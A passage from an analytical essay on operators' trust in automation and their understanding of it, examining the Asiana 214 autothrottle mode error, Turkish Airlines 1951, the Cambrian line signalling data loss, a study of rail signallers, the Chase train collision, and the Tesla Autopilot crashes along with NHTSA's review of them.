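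Training had encouraged this belief. An instructor had demonstrated wakeup to the trainee captain in a simulator, and Sumwalt writes that the trainee was "astonished" by it. The demonstration did not show that HOLD would prevent wakeup, the training slides did not mention the exception, and Boeing's operations manual was unclear about it. The trainee captain had good evidence that the protection existed and had never seen it fail.

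The captain may nevertheless have heard about the exception. Rosenkrans (2015) reports in *Lasting Impact* that a ground instructor at Asiana had encountered it in flight and said he had warned his students about it, including the captain. If so, the captain had what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge, because he did not apply it when it mattered. The instructor called the behaviour an "anomaly", but neither he nor the airline asked Boeing about it or had the manuals changed. Sumwalt says the instructor did not understand the behaviour himself. Both accounts can be true if the instructor knew what the autothrottle did but mistook a design feature for an anomaly.

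Many other pilots also misunderstood the autothrottle. FlightGlobal quotes Sumwalt as saying that an FAA test pilot flying a 787, which has a similar autothrottle, "did not understand this feature either". The head of training at a large 777 operator told the NTSB that he did not think the feature was widely known. Some pilots did know about it and called it the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change. Four years after the crash, Sumwalt asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether the autothrottle would wake up in HOLD at idle thrust, and the captain gave the wrong answer.

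The trainee captain, who trusted the autothrottle, told investigators that he was not sure he was ready to fly the 777, according to KQED. A pilot who doubts his own flying has more reason to rely on automation to control speed.

### Why nobody watched the speed

Poor understanding explains why the engines stayed at idle, but not why three pilots overlooked the airspeed for so long. Nobody added thrust until 28 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots. Cox finds this harder to understand than the mode error. He writes that the crew would have landed safely if they had pushed the thrust levers to the normal approach setting at 500 feet.

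At 500 feet the aircraft happened to be at the right speed, 137 knots, and almost exactly on the right path. To someone who thought the autothrottle was working, it would have looked as if the system had just brought the aircraft to that speed. But other instruments showed the engines at 24% of their maximum fan speed, when about 56% was normal, and a descent rate of 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing, but they continued, as pilots do in about 97% of such unstable approaches, according to industry figures cited by Lacagnina.

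The trainee captain then concentrated on the lights beside the runway, which change from white to red as an aircraft sinks below the correct path. He told investigators that he was afraid of failing his training flight if he saw four red lights. To stop the aircraft from sinking, he pulled the nose up, which made it lose speed faster. Lift varies with the square of airspeed, so at 110 knots a wing at the same angle produces about 64% of the lift it produces at 137 knots. He had to keep raising the nose to make up for the lost lift, and this added drag.

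William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator, said the instructor missed the low speed for about 17 seconds and the trainee captain missed it for at least 24. His explanation, which Rosenkrans reports, amounts to complacency while the pilots were busy with manual tasks. He added that people's expectations guide where they look. The NTSB likewise attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

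The trainee captain also lacked a clear physical warning that the aircraft was slowing. Pilots normally trim an aircraft, which means adjusting it so that it holds its speed without pressure on the control column. If it then slows down, they feel the column getting heavier. He had not trimmed after disconnecting the autopilot and was already pulling with a force of 15 to 20 pounds, so an increase to 23 pounds was hard to notice. Bramble suggested that the trainee captain's habit of not trimming might have come from flying the A320, which he did not trim by hand.

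Sumwalt similarly suggests that raising the nose would have worked on the Airbus, since its automation would have added thrust. Experience on the A320 could have encouraged the belief that the automation would maintain the speed. However, Airbus automation does not always do so. BEA, the French air accident investigator, describes an Airbus pilot who disengaged the automatic thrust by moving the levers to idle during a descent.

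Finally, the crew was slow to abandon the landing. The instructor and the trainee captain each believed that the other was responsible for that decision. Thomas quotes the trainee captain as saying that Korean culture makes it very hard for a junior pilot to make it. Culture may well have mattered, although the relief first officer, the most junior of the three, had called out "sink rate" three times. Culture would not explain why the instructor was slow to act. When he added thrust, the aircraft was about seven seconds from the seawall, and the engines needed several seconds to speed up from idle.

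### The dispute over cause

The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the crew managed the descent badly, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored airspeed inadequately, and decided too late to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and said that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately. The other contributing factors were poor communication in the cockpit, too little training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

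Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the airspeed. But it argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would maintain a safe speed, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so even after a pilot put it in HOLD. The airline also criticised the aircraft's warning system, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014). According to KQED, US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing had responded by putting clearer guidance in the 787's manuals, but not in the 777's.

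Boeing denied that the automation had contributed to the accident. Thomas quotes its statement that all of the aircraft's systems "performed as designed" and that pilots had used the system on several models for over 200 million flight hours and 55 million safe landings. AIN reports that Cox told the board Boeing's wide-body aircraft had used the same logic since the early 1980s.

Boeing's figures show that the exception rarely leads to an accident. They are weaker evidence of how well the design protects a crew that encounters the exception, because nearly all of those landings would have gone well whatever the autothrottle did in HOLD. The average for the hypothetical lane-keeping system in the first section was misleading in the same way. A system can also perform exactly as designed while its design makes a mistake more likely, and the NTSB said this happened on Flight 214.

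Asiana's own policy also weakens its argument, because it had made reliance on automation routine. The airline wanted pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. Nearly 20% of its Boeing 777 landings were automatic. A simulator instructor told investigators that manual flying was a "big scare for everybody". Cox writes that the pilots trusted the automation and relied on it "as they were taught". This background makes the crew's trust easier to understand and moves part of the responsibility to the people who trained them, much as Lützhöft and Dekker argued about Royal Majesty.

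The board's members disagreed about the remedy. The board found that wakeup, had it been available, would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which "may have prevented the accident". Sumwalt therefore wanted to recommend that Boeing redesign the wakeup logic, but the other members outvoted him three to one and settled for less specific measures. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reports a recommendation that Boeing "develop and evaluate" changes to keep an aircraft's speed, height and thrust at safe levels. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) letter to the FAA, the NTSB also asked for a review of how the 777 controls airspeed.

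Of the cases so far, Asiana 214 best matches the Delft claim. The crew's statements and behaviour both point to high trust, and the knowledge they lacked was specific and important. Knowing about HOLD would have given even a pilot who trusted the autothrottle a reason to add thrust himself, and a pilot who kept checking the speed would have had 28 seconds to notice the problem without that knowledge. Fatigue, a rushed descent and weak supervision also contributed, so trust and ignorance may not have been enough to cause the crash on their own.

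### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

Four years earlier, a fault had caused an autothrottle to reduce thrust too soon on another approach. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was descending towards Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a false reading of −8 feet. The autothrottle used that altimeter, so it entered the mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown while the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the approach path, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing nine people.

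In both crashes, the crew included a pilot in training and a third pilot, and they let the speed fall while the engines were at idle. The Turkish crew had reason not to be alarmed by low thrust, because they had joined the approach path from above and needed to slow down.

The Asiana crew did not know what a mode did, whereas the Turkish crew had to recognise that one bad input had put the autothrottle in the wrong mode. In the terms of the Delft claim, the Asiana case is mainly unexpected behaviour and the Turkish case is an unrecognised failure. In both cases, regularly checking the airspeed would have revealed the problem.

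The remedy for the type of failure seen on the Turkish Airlines flight was mainly technical. In a US Department of Transportation notice, the FAA later proposed that airlines replace or rework certain 737 autothrottle computers so that a "single, undetected, erroneous radio altimeter output" could no longer cause such a failure.

### What pilots know about modes

Bramble cited a 2012 study to show that the Asiana captain's incomplete knowledge was not unusual for someone new to an aircraft. In it, 60% of the pilots said they did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown the aircraft on regular flights for about three months. They estimated that they had learned about 42% of what they knew about it on such flights rather than in the classroom. Both figures are self-reported, and pilots who feel comfortable with the automation may still misunderstand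 it.

In September 2013, two months after the crash, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry published a large study of flight-deck automation. It found that pilots still made errors because they were confused about modes. According to Cox's summary, it also found that automation had contributed significantly to safety for many years, but that pilots sometimes relied on it too much and might be reluctant to intervene. The group recommended that airlines base their policies on managing the flight path, for which pilots are always responsible, instead of on using automated systems.

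This advice could protect even a pilot who does not understand the modes. If the aircraft is too slow, the pilot should correct its speed first and work out the reason afterwards. This takes practice in flying by hand. The FAA issued a safety alert on manual flying in 2013 and revised its rules for airlines to require more manually flown manoeuvres in training.

After Asiana 214, the NTSB asked Boeing to improve its teaching about autothrottle modes and to have the simulator demonstration include the circumstances in which the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) letter to Asiana, it asked for more manual flying, both in training and on regular flights. It also asked the FAA to convene experts to identify the best ways to teach pilots about automation, a question that trials of pilot training address. Bramble said that overreliance is difficult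 to eliminate through practice.

### A software fix and its side effect

Boeing eventually changed the 777's software so that the autothrottle would activate automatically even in HOLD, as Sumwalt had wanted. Boeing had warned in 2014 that changes to the design could have unintended consequences, and the new version, 17B, did introduce another fault. FlightGlobal describes an incident in which a pilot abandoned a landing and pushed the levers forward from idle. The autothrottle should have disconnected, but it moved them back to idle, and the aircraft became too slow.

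A further version, 17C, corrected the fault. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) made 17C compulsory and estimated that it affected 353 aircraft registered in the United States. The order took effect on 23 April 2024 and gave operators 36 months to comply, until April 2027, almost fourteen years after the crash. The FAA had not previously required airlines to install the low-speed protection in 17B.

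The FAA has also come to treat some pilot misunderstandings as safety defects in the aircraft. In a 2023 proposal on the 787, it described an unsafe condition in which the crew "may believe the airplane systems will prevent" too low a speed when the systems do not. A 2022 bulletin on the 777 and 787 dealt with a different gap in pilots' knowledge. If the altitude-hold mode is active before take-off, the flight director can display a command to lower the nose just after lift-off. The FAA noted that this behaviour "may not be known to all pilots", and Boeing sent operators instructions for dealing with it.

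In a directive, the FAA (2025) required new flight-director software on the 777 because pilots who disconnected the autopilot might follow misleading guidance without checking their other instruments. The FAA warned that this could lead to a late touchdown, a runway excursion or a crash into terrain. The pilots' union and Boeing supported the change.

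## Railway signalling: lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line and a study of signallers

On the morning of 20 October 2017, a passenger train in north-west Wales ran at about 80 km/h through a stretch of track with a temporary limit of 30 km/h. There was no accident. The signalling system had stopped sending the limit to trains the night before, but the signallers' screen still showed it as in force.

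The pilots of Asiana 214 could have discovered their mistake by looking at the airspeed, but the check that the Cambrian signallers had to make relied on a screen that was wrong. The companies that designed and approved the system had the most important gap in understanding, so the trust in this case was spread across several organisations.

### How a speed limit reaches the train

Since 2011 the Cambrian lines have used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which replaces trackside signals with radio messages. Each message gives a train permission to travel along part of the line and sets a maximum speed. The driver sees this speed on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it.

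Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force at the time, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). All were near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. For example, someone who can see a train 100 metres away has 12 seconds to get clear if it is travelling at 30 km/h, but only 4.5 seconds if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

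A temporary restriction reached the train in three steps, and a fourth allowed the signallers to check it:

1. A signaller at the Machynlleth control centre typed the restriction into a terminal.
2. A server stored it and sent it to the radio block centre, the computer that produces the messages to trains.
3. The radio block centre included the restriction in its messages, and the train displayed and enforced it.
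4. The radio block centre reported back which restrictions it held. The server compared these with the signaller's entries, and the terminal showed green flags if they matched and red flags if they did not.

When the radio block centre restarted, it kept permanent speed limits in its memory but lost temporary restrictions, so the server had to send those again each time.

### The restart and the green flags

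The radio block centre restarted itself shortly after 23:00 on 19 October. A train at Machynlleth had requested a piece of track that it had given up and the system had since allocated to another train. A restart was the safe response to such a conflict, and restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.

This one erased all seven restrictions. The server did not send them again, because a part of its software called the Operation thread had stopped working. RAIB thinks a corrupted database probably caused this, but could not be certain because staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while trying to restore the service.

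The Operation thread also passed the radio block centre's reports to the signallers' terminal. After the thread stopped, the terminal received no new information about the restrictions and kept showing the old ones with green flags. The server had alarms for a broken connection to the terminal or to the radio block centre, but both connections were still working and nothing monitored the thread that linked them.

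Before restarting the train service, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the screen with a printed list, and the two matched. The button for unlocking the radio block centre, which should have stayed inactive if the data disagreed, was also active. Normal working resumed at about 23:19.

The fault gave two possible clues. After a normal restart the flags came back one by one, but with this fault they all came back at once. The signallers did not have to watch this, and RAIB found no evidence that they noticed anything unusual. The server would also have briefly displayed an "unknown exception" message on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the staff's training nor the manual mentioned such messages.

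Suppose that the server fails to send the restrictions after one restart in 1,000, and that the screen wrongly shows green flags equally often. The two faults would coincide once in a million restarts if they were independent, but once in 1,000 if a single fault caused both, however carefully the signaller read the screen. The position-fix alarm on Royal Majesty had a similar weakness, because it compared two positions that came from the same instruments.

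European requirements called for the highest of four safety levels for speed information, but the server was designed only to the second-lowest. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had counted on an independent check by the signallers to make up the difference.

### Four trains the next morning

Trains started running at 07:17. The first three drivers to cross the affected section did not report a problem. The fourth passed through the restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at around 10:02, at about 80 km/h, and then reported a fault with the information on the cab display. A signalling technician investigated and found that trains were not receiving any temporary restrictions.

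Restarting the equipment did not help. The technician eventually deleted the stored data with advice from an Ansaldo STS engineer, and staff re-entered all the restrictions by hand. The restrictions then reached the cab of a test train, and normal service resumed at 15:50.

The drivers had a weekly notice of temporary speed restrictions that did not depend on the signalling computers. The railway's rules require them to read it and to report any restriction missing from the display. On lines with conventional signals, trackside signs and a warning sound in the cab also remind drivers of the restrictions. The Cambrian lines had no such signs because the display was supposed to make them unnecessary.

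RAIB suggests that staff rely so heavily on the displayed speed that it "may override their recollection" of the notices. This plausibly explains why the first three drivers said nothing, but there are other possible explanations. The restrictions had been in place for one to three years, although the industry standard normally allows six months, so a driver who noticed one was missing might have assumed somebody had finally lifted it.

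### Who relied on what

| Who | What they relied on | What they did not know | Could they have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers | The green flags and the unlock button | The screen could show old data | Hardly, with the information they had |
| First three drivers | Probably the cab display | Restrictions were missing from it | Yes, from the weekly notice |
| Signalling technicians | The server to reload restrictions after a restart | The server could stop doing so without an alarm | Probably not, since the manual did not explain the error message |
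| Ansaldo STS (supplier) | The signallers' check | One fault could stop the upload and make the check useless | Yes, by analysing how the software could fail |
| Lloyd's Register Rail (independent safety assessor) | A review by SNCF, the French national railway | The French design changed after the review | Possibly, by asking for more evidence |
| Network Rail (client) | The supplier's documents and the assessor's work | The requirements left out a vital safeguard | RAIB thinks so, but Network Rail probably lacked the experience |

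RAIB did not measure anyone's trust, so the table shows reliance, and trust is an inference from it.

Ansaldo STS had a good opportunity to prevent the incident while developing the same type of server for a French high-speed line. There it changed the radio block centre so that temporary restrictions would survive a restart, because French signallers had no terminal on which to check them. It could have made the same change on the Cambrian lines, but considered this unnecessary because it relied on the signallers there, who in turn relied on their screen to check the restrictions.

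The software requirements left out the safeguard of a separate path for the data on the signallers' screen. Engineers in France wrote the requirements, and a team in Spain developed the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that the check needed its own data path, since nobody had written this down.

The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to exposing the problem when it objected, in its most serious category of comment, that it had seen no full independent assessment of the server. It withdrew the objection after receiving SNCF's review, which dated from before the French line opened and before the change to the server's memory. *Investigating Software Failures*, a presentation about the incident, includes people, processes and organisations in the system along with the hardware and software. That is sensible here, because each organisation had some reason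 to think that another had covered the risk.

This was an unrecognised failure in the terms of the Delft claim. The signallers relied on the automation and did not understand how it could fail, but less trust would hardly have helped them, because a suspicious signaller who compared the screen with the list again would have got the same result. Asking a driver what the cab display showed would have revealed the fault, but the signallers had no particular reason to ask. The claim fits Ansaldo STS better, although a supplier is not an operator. The drivers differ from both, because they could have noticed the missing restrictions without knowing anything about the server.

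After the incident, Machynlleth introduced checks that did not depend on the terminal. At first, staff had to enter every restriction by hand after a restart and send out a test train. Later they used a separate data logger to verify the upload, and maintenance staff checked daily that trains were receiving the restrictions. RAIB also recommended a technical solution to remove the reliance on such procedures. Stewart (2024) wrote in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that the rail regulator had closed this recommendation and planned no further action.

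### How signallers use automatic route setting

The Cambrian incident provides little evidence about how trust and understanding are related when signalling automation works normally. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports a study of this relationship in four British signalling centres. The Delft review excluded research on traffic controllers and included only three rail studies.

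The signallers worked with Automatic Route Setting, which uses the timetable to set routes for trains and determines which should go first when some are late. It does not show in advance which route it will set. A signaller who disagrees with what it is likely to do can set a route before it does, or switch it off for a section of track. Signallers rarely switch it off completely.

Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of the system. They carried out 24 observations of 90 minutes each, always between 16:30 and 18:00, so that signallers at the same workstation would have nearly identical traffic. A researcher recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds, giving 1,080 records per observation.

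| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

Signallers differed a great deal, even at the same workstation. But nobody left a workstation for more than three minutes, and signallers sometimes intervened after leaning back and watching passively. A relaxed posture therefore did not necessarily mean they had stopped paying attention.

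After the observation, each signaller rated 19 statements such as "I trust ARS" and "I understand how ARS works". Trust was neutral on average, and three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted the system. All the signallers agreed that it performed well in normal conditions but thought it performed badly during disruption. Their trust looks like specific trust in Lee and See's sense, because it varied with the conditions.

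The researchers then compared signallers who intervened a lot with those who intervened little, relative to others at the same workstation. They left out repeat questionnaires and two observations with significant disruption, so the analysis covered 19 people. The eight who intervened least reported more trust in the system than the five who intervened most. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, and that they could rely on it to function properly. Ratings of its competence did not differ significantly between the groups.

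Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding distinguished the groups better than reliability or competence, the two factors laboratory studies had emphasised. This does not show that reliability matters less, because all the signallers used the same dependable system, and a quality that everyone rates highly cannot explain why some people intervene more than others. If the system had often broken down, reliability might well have mattered most.

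The sample was also small for so many comparisons. Testing 19 statements against monitoring, intervention and quiet time gives 57 comparisons, of which about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The researchers found nine significant differences, seven of them for intervention. This suggests a real pattern, but any single difference could be due to chance.

### What the observations can show about cause

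Signallers who intervened less tended to report more trust in the automation and better understanding of it, but the study cannot show which came first. Understanding the system may allow a signaller to leave it alone, but signallers who leave it alone and see that all goes well may also come to feel that they understand it. Alternatively, some signallers may intervene often and rate the automation poorly because they are confident in their own judgement.

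Signallers also rated their own understanding. A signaller who trusts the system may overestimate how well he understands it, and the questionnaire would not reveal this. Before the crash, the Asiana captain might have rated his understanding of the autothrottle as good.

Ninety minutes may also be too short to measure a person's habits. The researchers observed one signaller twice at the same workstation, which was reportedly running smoothly both days, but he intervened far more in one session than in the other. They could not explain the difference.

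An experiment could test the cause more directly by teaching a randomly chosen half of the signallers how the system sets its priorities and comparing how often the two halves intervene. It would also need to record whether the interventions were useful. Balfe and colleagues did not measure this, so they cannot say whether the signallers who intervened least were working efficiently or missing problems.

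The signallers who intervened least scored higher on both trust and understanding, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the Delft claim. Balfe and colleagues raise a related concern, that operators who understand automation and have faith in it may be more willing to leave it unmonitored. Consistent with this, signallers with more quiet time were more likely to find the system easy to understand and to assume it was right when they were unsure. But when signallers were compared by monitoring time, there were no significant differences in trust or understanding.

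### The taped whistle at Chase, Maryland

Papadimitriou and colleagues cite a 1987 accident near Baltimore as an example of too little reliance on automation. Drawing on a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, they say the investigation suggested that the drivers had ignored visual and auditory warnings in the cab. The accident report only partly supports this.

On 4 January 1987, three coupled locomotives belonging to the freight company Conrail passed a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, and entered the path of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at about 200 km/h. Sixteen people died. The NTSB's *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94* (1988) gave the probable cause as the Conrail driver's impairment from marijuana and the lack of equipment that would have stopped the locomotives automatically.

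The cab had a display that repeated the signals, and a whistle that sounded if the driver did not acknowledge a change to a more restrictive one. Investigators found the whistle wrapped in duct tape. Its normal volume of 95 to 105 decibels would have been very hard to miss, but with the tape on, the investigators could not hear it over the idling engine of a neighbouring locomotive. The crew is therefore very unlikely to have heard the warning and ignored it. They also missed the visual signals, which the NTSB attributed to inattention or distraction.

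Whoever taped the whistle was rejecting the automation, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. They write that false alarms commonly cause it. The NTSB mentions only that the whistle could be irritating, so the tape is not good evidence of distrust. Inspectors reportedly found six to eight other taped whistles on Conrail locomotives.

The NTSB could not establish whether the crew had applied the tape. If the driver did not know about it, the NTSB thought he might have been relying on the whistle to alert him to signal changes. In that case he would have been trusting a warning device without knowing it was disabled. That is close to the Delft claim, but the opposite of how the Delft review uses the accident. He told investigators that the whistle had made a faint sound when he tested it before departure, but the NTSB doubted he had tested it properly. His impairment makes it hard to judge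 how much trust or distrust contributed.

An earlier accident shows more clearly how one person's disuse can endanger others. In Wyoming in 1979, a brakeman on a Union Pacific train muted the same kind of whistle with a rag. A different crew later took over the train, passed a restrictive signal and hit another train, killing two people. On the NTSB's recommendation, Union Pacific then made the brakes apply automatically if a driver did not acknowledge such a signal.

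## Tesla Autopilot crashes and what drivers believed the system could do

Pilots, ship's officers and signallers have professional training, even if it leaves gaps. Anyone with an ordinary driving licence can buy a car with partial driving automation, and may learn about its limits only from the owner's manual or from using it. Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

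These drivers' beliefs are also harder to establish. The Asiana pilots survived and answered investigators' questions, but the drivers in the Autopilot crashes at Williston in 2016 and Mountain View in 2018 died. Investigators had to infer a good deal from recorded data about how the two men used the system.

### Williston: a truck the car could not detect

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, when a truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car, traveling at 74 mph (119 km/h) in a 65 mph zone, hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off the roof and killed the driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the truck.

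Tesla had designed the car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane. The emergency braking could also respond to an unidentified object, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The recorded data contain no sign that the car detected the trailer.

Emergency braking systems at the time normally could not handle crossing traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed their systems to do so in cars up to the 2016 model year. In NHTSA's track tests, a Mercedes did no better at this than the Tesla. As in the Asiana 214 crash, nothing had broken, and NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

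A driver watching the road could have stopped. The weather was clear, and the car came over a slight crest about 345 metres from the junction, 10.4 seconds before impact. The driver had less than 10.4 seconds to react, because a witness saw the car come over the crest before the truck began to turn. But at the braking rate assumed in the first section, a car needs only about 80 metres to stop from 74 mph, a distance it covers in 2.4 seconds at that speed. The NTSB concluded that both drivers could see far enough to have prevented the crash.

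### Where Tesla meant drivers to use Autopilot

Tesla's owner's manual restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Traffic joins and leaves a limited-access road by ramps, so no vehicles cross it. US-27A has junctions and private driveways, so it is unsuitable for a system that cannot detect crossing traffic.

Drivers could easily have misread this advice, since US-27A is a highway in the ordinary sense. Tesla specified highways with entry and exit ramps elsewhere in the manual, but drivers had to find this in a ten-page section with 16 warnings and 4 cautions.

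The software also allowed much more than the manual did. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, where the driver could set a speed of up to 90 mph. Earlier in the trip, it had let him use Autopilot on a two-lane road with no central divider. Anyone who judged by what the car allowed would have concluded that Autopilot was suitable for both roads. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, which would protect even drivers who had not read the manual.

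### What the Williston driver knew

Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the turning force their hands applied to the steering wheel. The weight of their hands alone was enough to register.

| Recorded on the last trip | |
|---|---|
| Length of the trip | 41 minutes |
| Time on Autopilot | 37 minutes |
| Time with hands detected while on Autopilot | 25 seconds, on seven occasions |
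| Longest period without hands detected | Nearly 6 minutes |
| Messages telling the driver to hold the wheel | 7 |
| Messages followed by a chime | 6 |
| Driver's last action | Setting the speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash |

The system detected the driver's hands on the wheel about 1% of the time, which shows how rarely he held it but not how often he looked at the road. The NTSB considered steering force a poor measure of attention because a driver can touch the wheel without looking up.

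After seven of these messages in one trip, he almost certainly knew that he ought to be holding the wheel. But he responded each time before the second, louder chime and could then take his hands off again, so he may have learned that an occasional touch was enough.

It is much less certain what the driver knew about Autopilot's limits with crossing traffic. The NTSB wrote that he "either did not know of or did not heed" the guidance in the manual, but concluded that the way he used Autopilot indicated both overreliance and "a lack of understanding of system limitations". The evidence of overreliance is good, but the conclusion about understanding goes beyond the data, because a driver who knew the limits and ignored them could have left the same record. This is a real possibility, since he had eight speeding violations in about five years and so had repeatedly broken a rule that every driver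 knows.

The NTSB also could not find out what he was doing instead of watching the road. It found no evidence that he was using his phone, but the phone was too badly damaged to examine conclusively.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way combined with the car driver's inattention, which it blamed on his overreliance on Autopilot. It said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long. The truck driver had used marijuana at some point before the crash, but the NTSB could not determine whether it had impaired him.

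After Tesla changed the software in September 2016, the first warning on preferred roads above 45 mph came after two or three minutes without hands on the wheel, instead of up to five. A driver who triggered warnings three times lost Autosteer for an hour or until restarting the car. Under that rule, the Williston driver might have lost Autosteer before he reached the truck. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

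### Mountain View: a driver who knew about the problem

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and steered into the gore, the triangle of road where a ramp separates from a highway. It hit a crash attenuator, a cushion that protects vehicles from the end of a barrier. The driver had complained about how Autopilot behaved at that spot.

In its full report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB attributed the crash to the limits of the system, which steered the car into the gore area between diverging lanes, and to the driver's failure to respond. It thought he had relied too much on Autopilot and had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

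Ignorance alone cannot explain this crash. The driver knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot, even if he did not know why, whereas the Williston driver may have lacked that kind of knowledge. In Lee and See's terms, the trust of the driver in this crash should have dropped as he approached the spot and recovered once he was past it.

One explanation is that this knowledge was inert, like that of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment. A simpler explanation is that a driver has to know where he is to apply what he knows about a place, and someone absorbed in a game may not know where he is. If so, understanding a system's limits helps little without situation awareness. The driver may also have accepted the risk because he had always corrected the steering in time before, although this is conjecture.

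In *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, Ulahannan, Florek and colleagues question whether "driver distraction" is the right classification for what happened. "Distraction" implies that something drew the driver's attention away from a task he was trying to do. If he was playing a game, he had chosen to stop doing the task, and he is unlikely to have done that in a car that could not steer itself. This makes his phone use partly a result of his reliance on Autopilot, so the two causes the NTSB named are not really separate.

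### The 2024 analysis of Autopilot crashes

Two crashes are too few to show how often drivers fail to respond. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It examined 446 in detail, using video and vehicle data where available, and relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts for the other 510.

NHTSA excluded about half of the crashes, for example because another vehicle was at fault, there was too little data, or Autopilot was not on. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary of the investigation, divides the remaining 467 crashes into three types.

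| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer | 111 |

The frontal crashes most resemble the one at Williston. Thirteen of them were fatal, killing 14 people. One was in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, where a Tesla at highway speed hit a truck that was turning across its path, as had happened at Williston seven years earlier. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

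For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with ten seconds or more. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

Investigators could also establish how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver did not brake or began braking less than a second before impact. The equivalent figure for steering was 78%. One second of hard braking slows a car from 108 km/h to about 83 km/h, so even the drivers who braked in that last second were still travelling fast at impact.

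These percentages apply only to drivers who crashed, not to Autopilot users in general. A driver who looks up and brakes in time avoids the crash, so late responses are bound to be common among crashes, with or without automation. NHTSA gives no comparable figure for cars without automation. The visibility figures are better evidence of inattention, because a driver who is watching the road is unlikely to miss an obstacle for five seconds.

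It is also unclear how often Autopilot users crash. Tesla receives data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore based its conclusions on the circumstances of the crashes rather than on a simple comparison of crash rates.

### Drivers who did not know Autosteer was off

The 111 crashes that followed an unintended Autosteer switch-off look like mode errors. If a driver turned the wheel firmly enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

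These drivers apparently thought Autosteer was on when it was off. The crew of Manawanui made the opposite mistake, thinking the autopilot was off. A driver could know that turning the wheel switches off Autosteer and still not notice having done it, so the problem was that the drivers did not know which mode the car was in.

Autopilot's design made this mistake easier. When a driver tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested stopped centring the car while the driver steered and resumed automatically afterwards, so the driver could make a small correction without having to remember to switch anything back on.

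### Expectations and the name "Autopilot"

NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It reasoned that Autopilot encouraged confidence because it was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving, yet it did little to make sure that drivers paid attention. Drivers had crashed even though they met Tesla's own criteria for being attentive. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a system that encouraged confidence with weak checks on attention. Drivers of other makes also crash while using partial automation, as in the two Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024 that the NTSB investigated.

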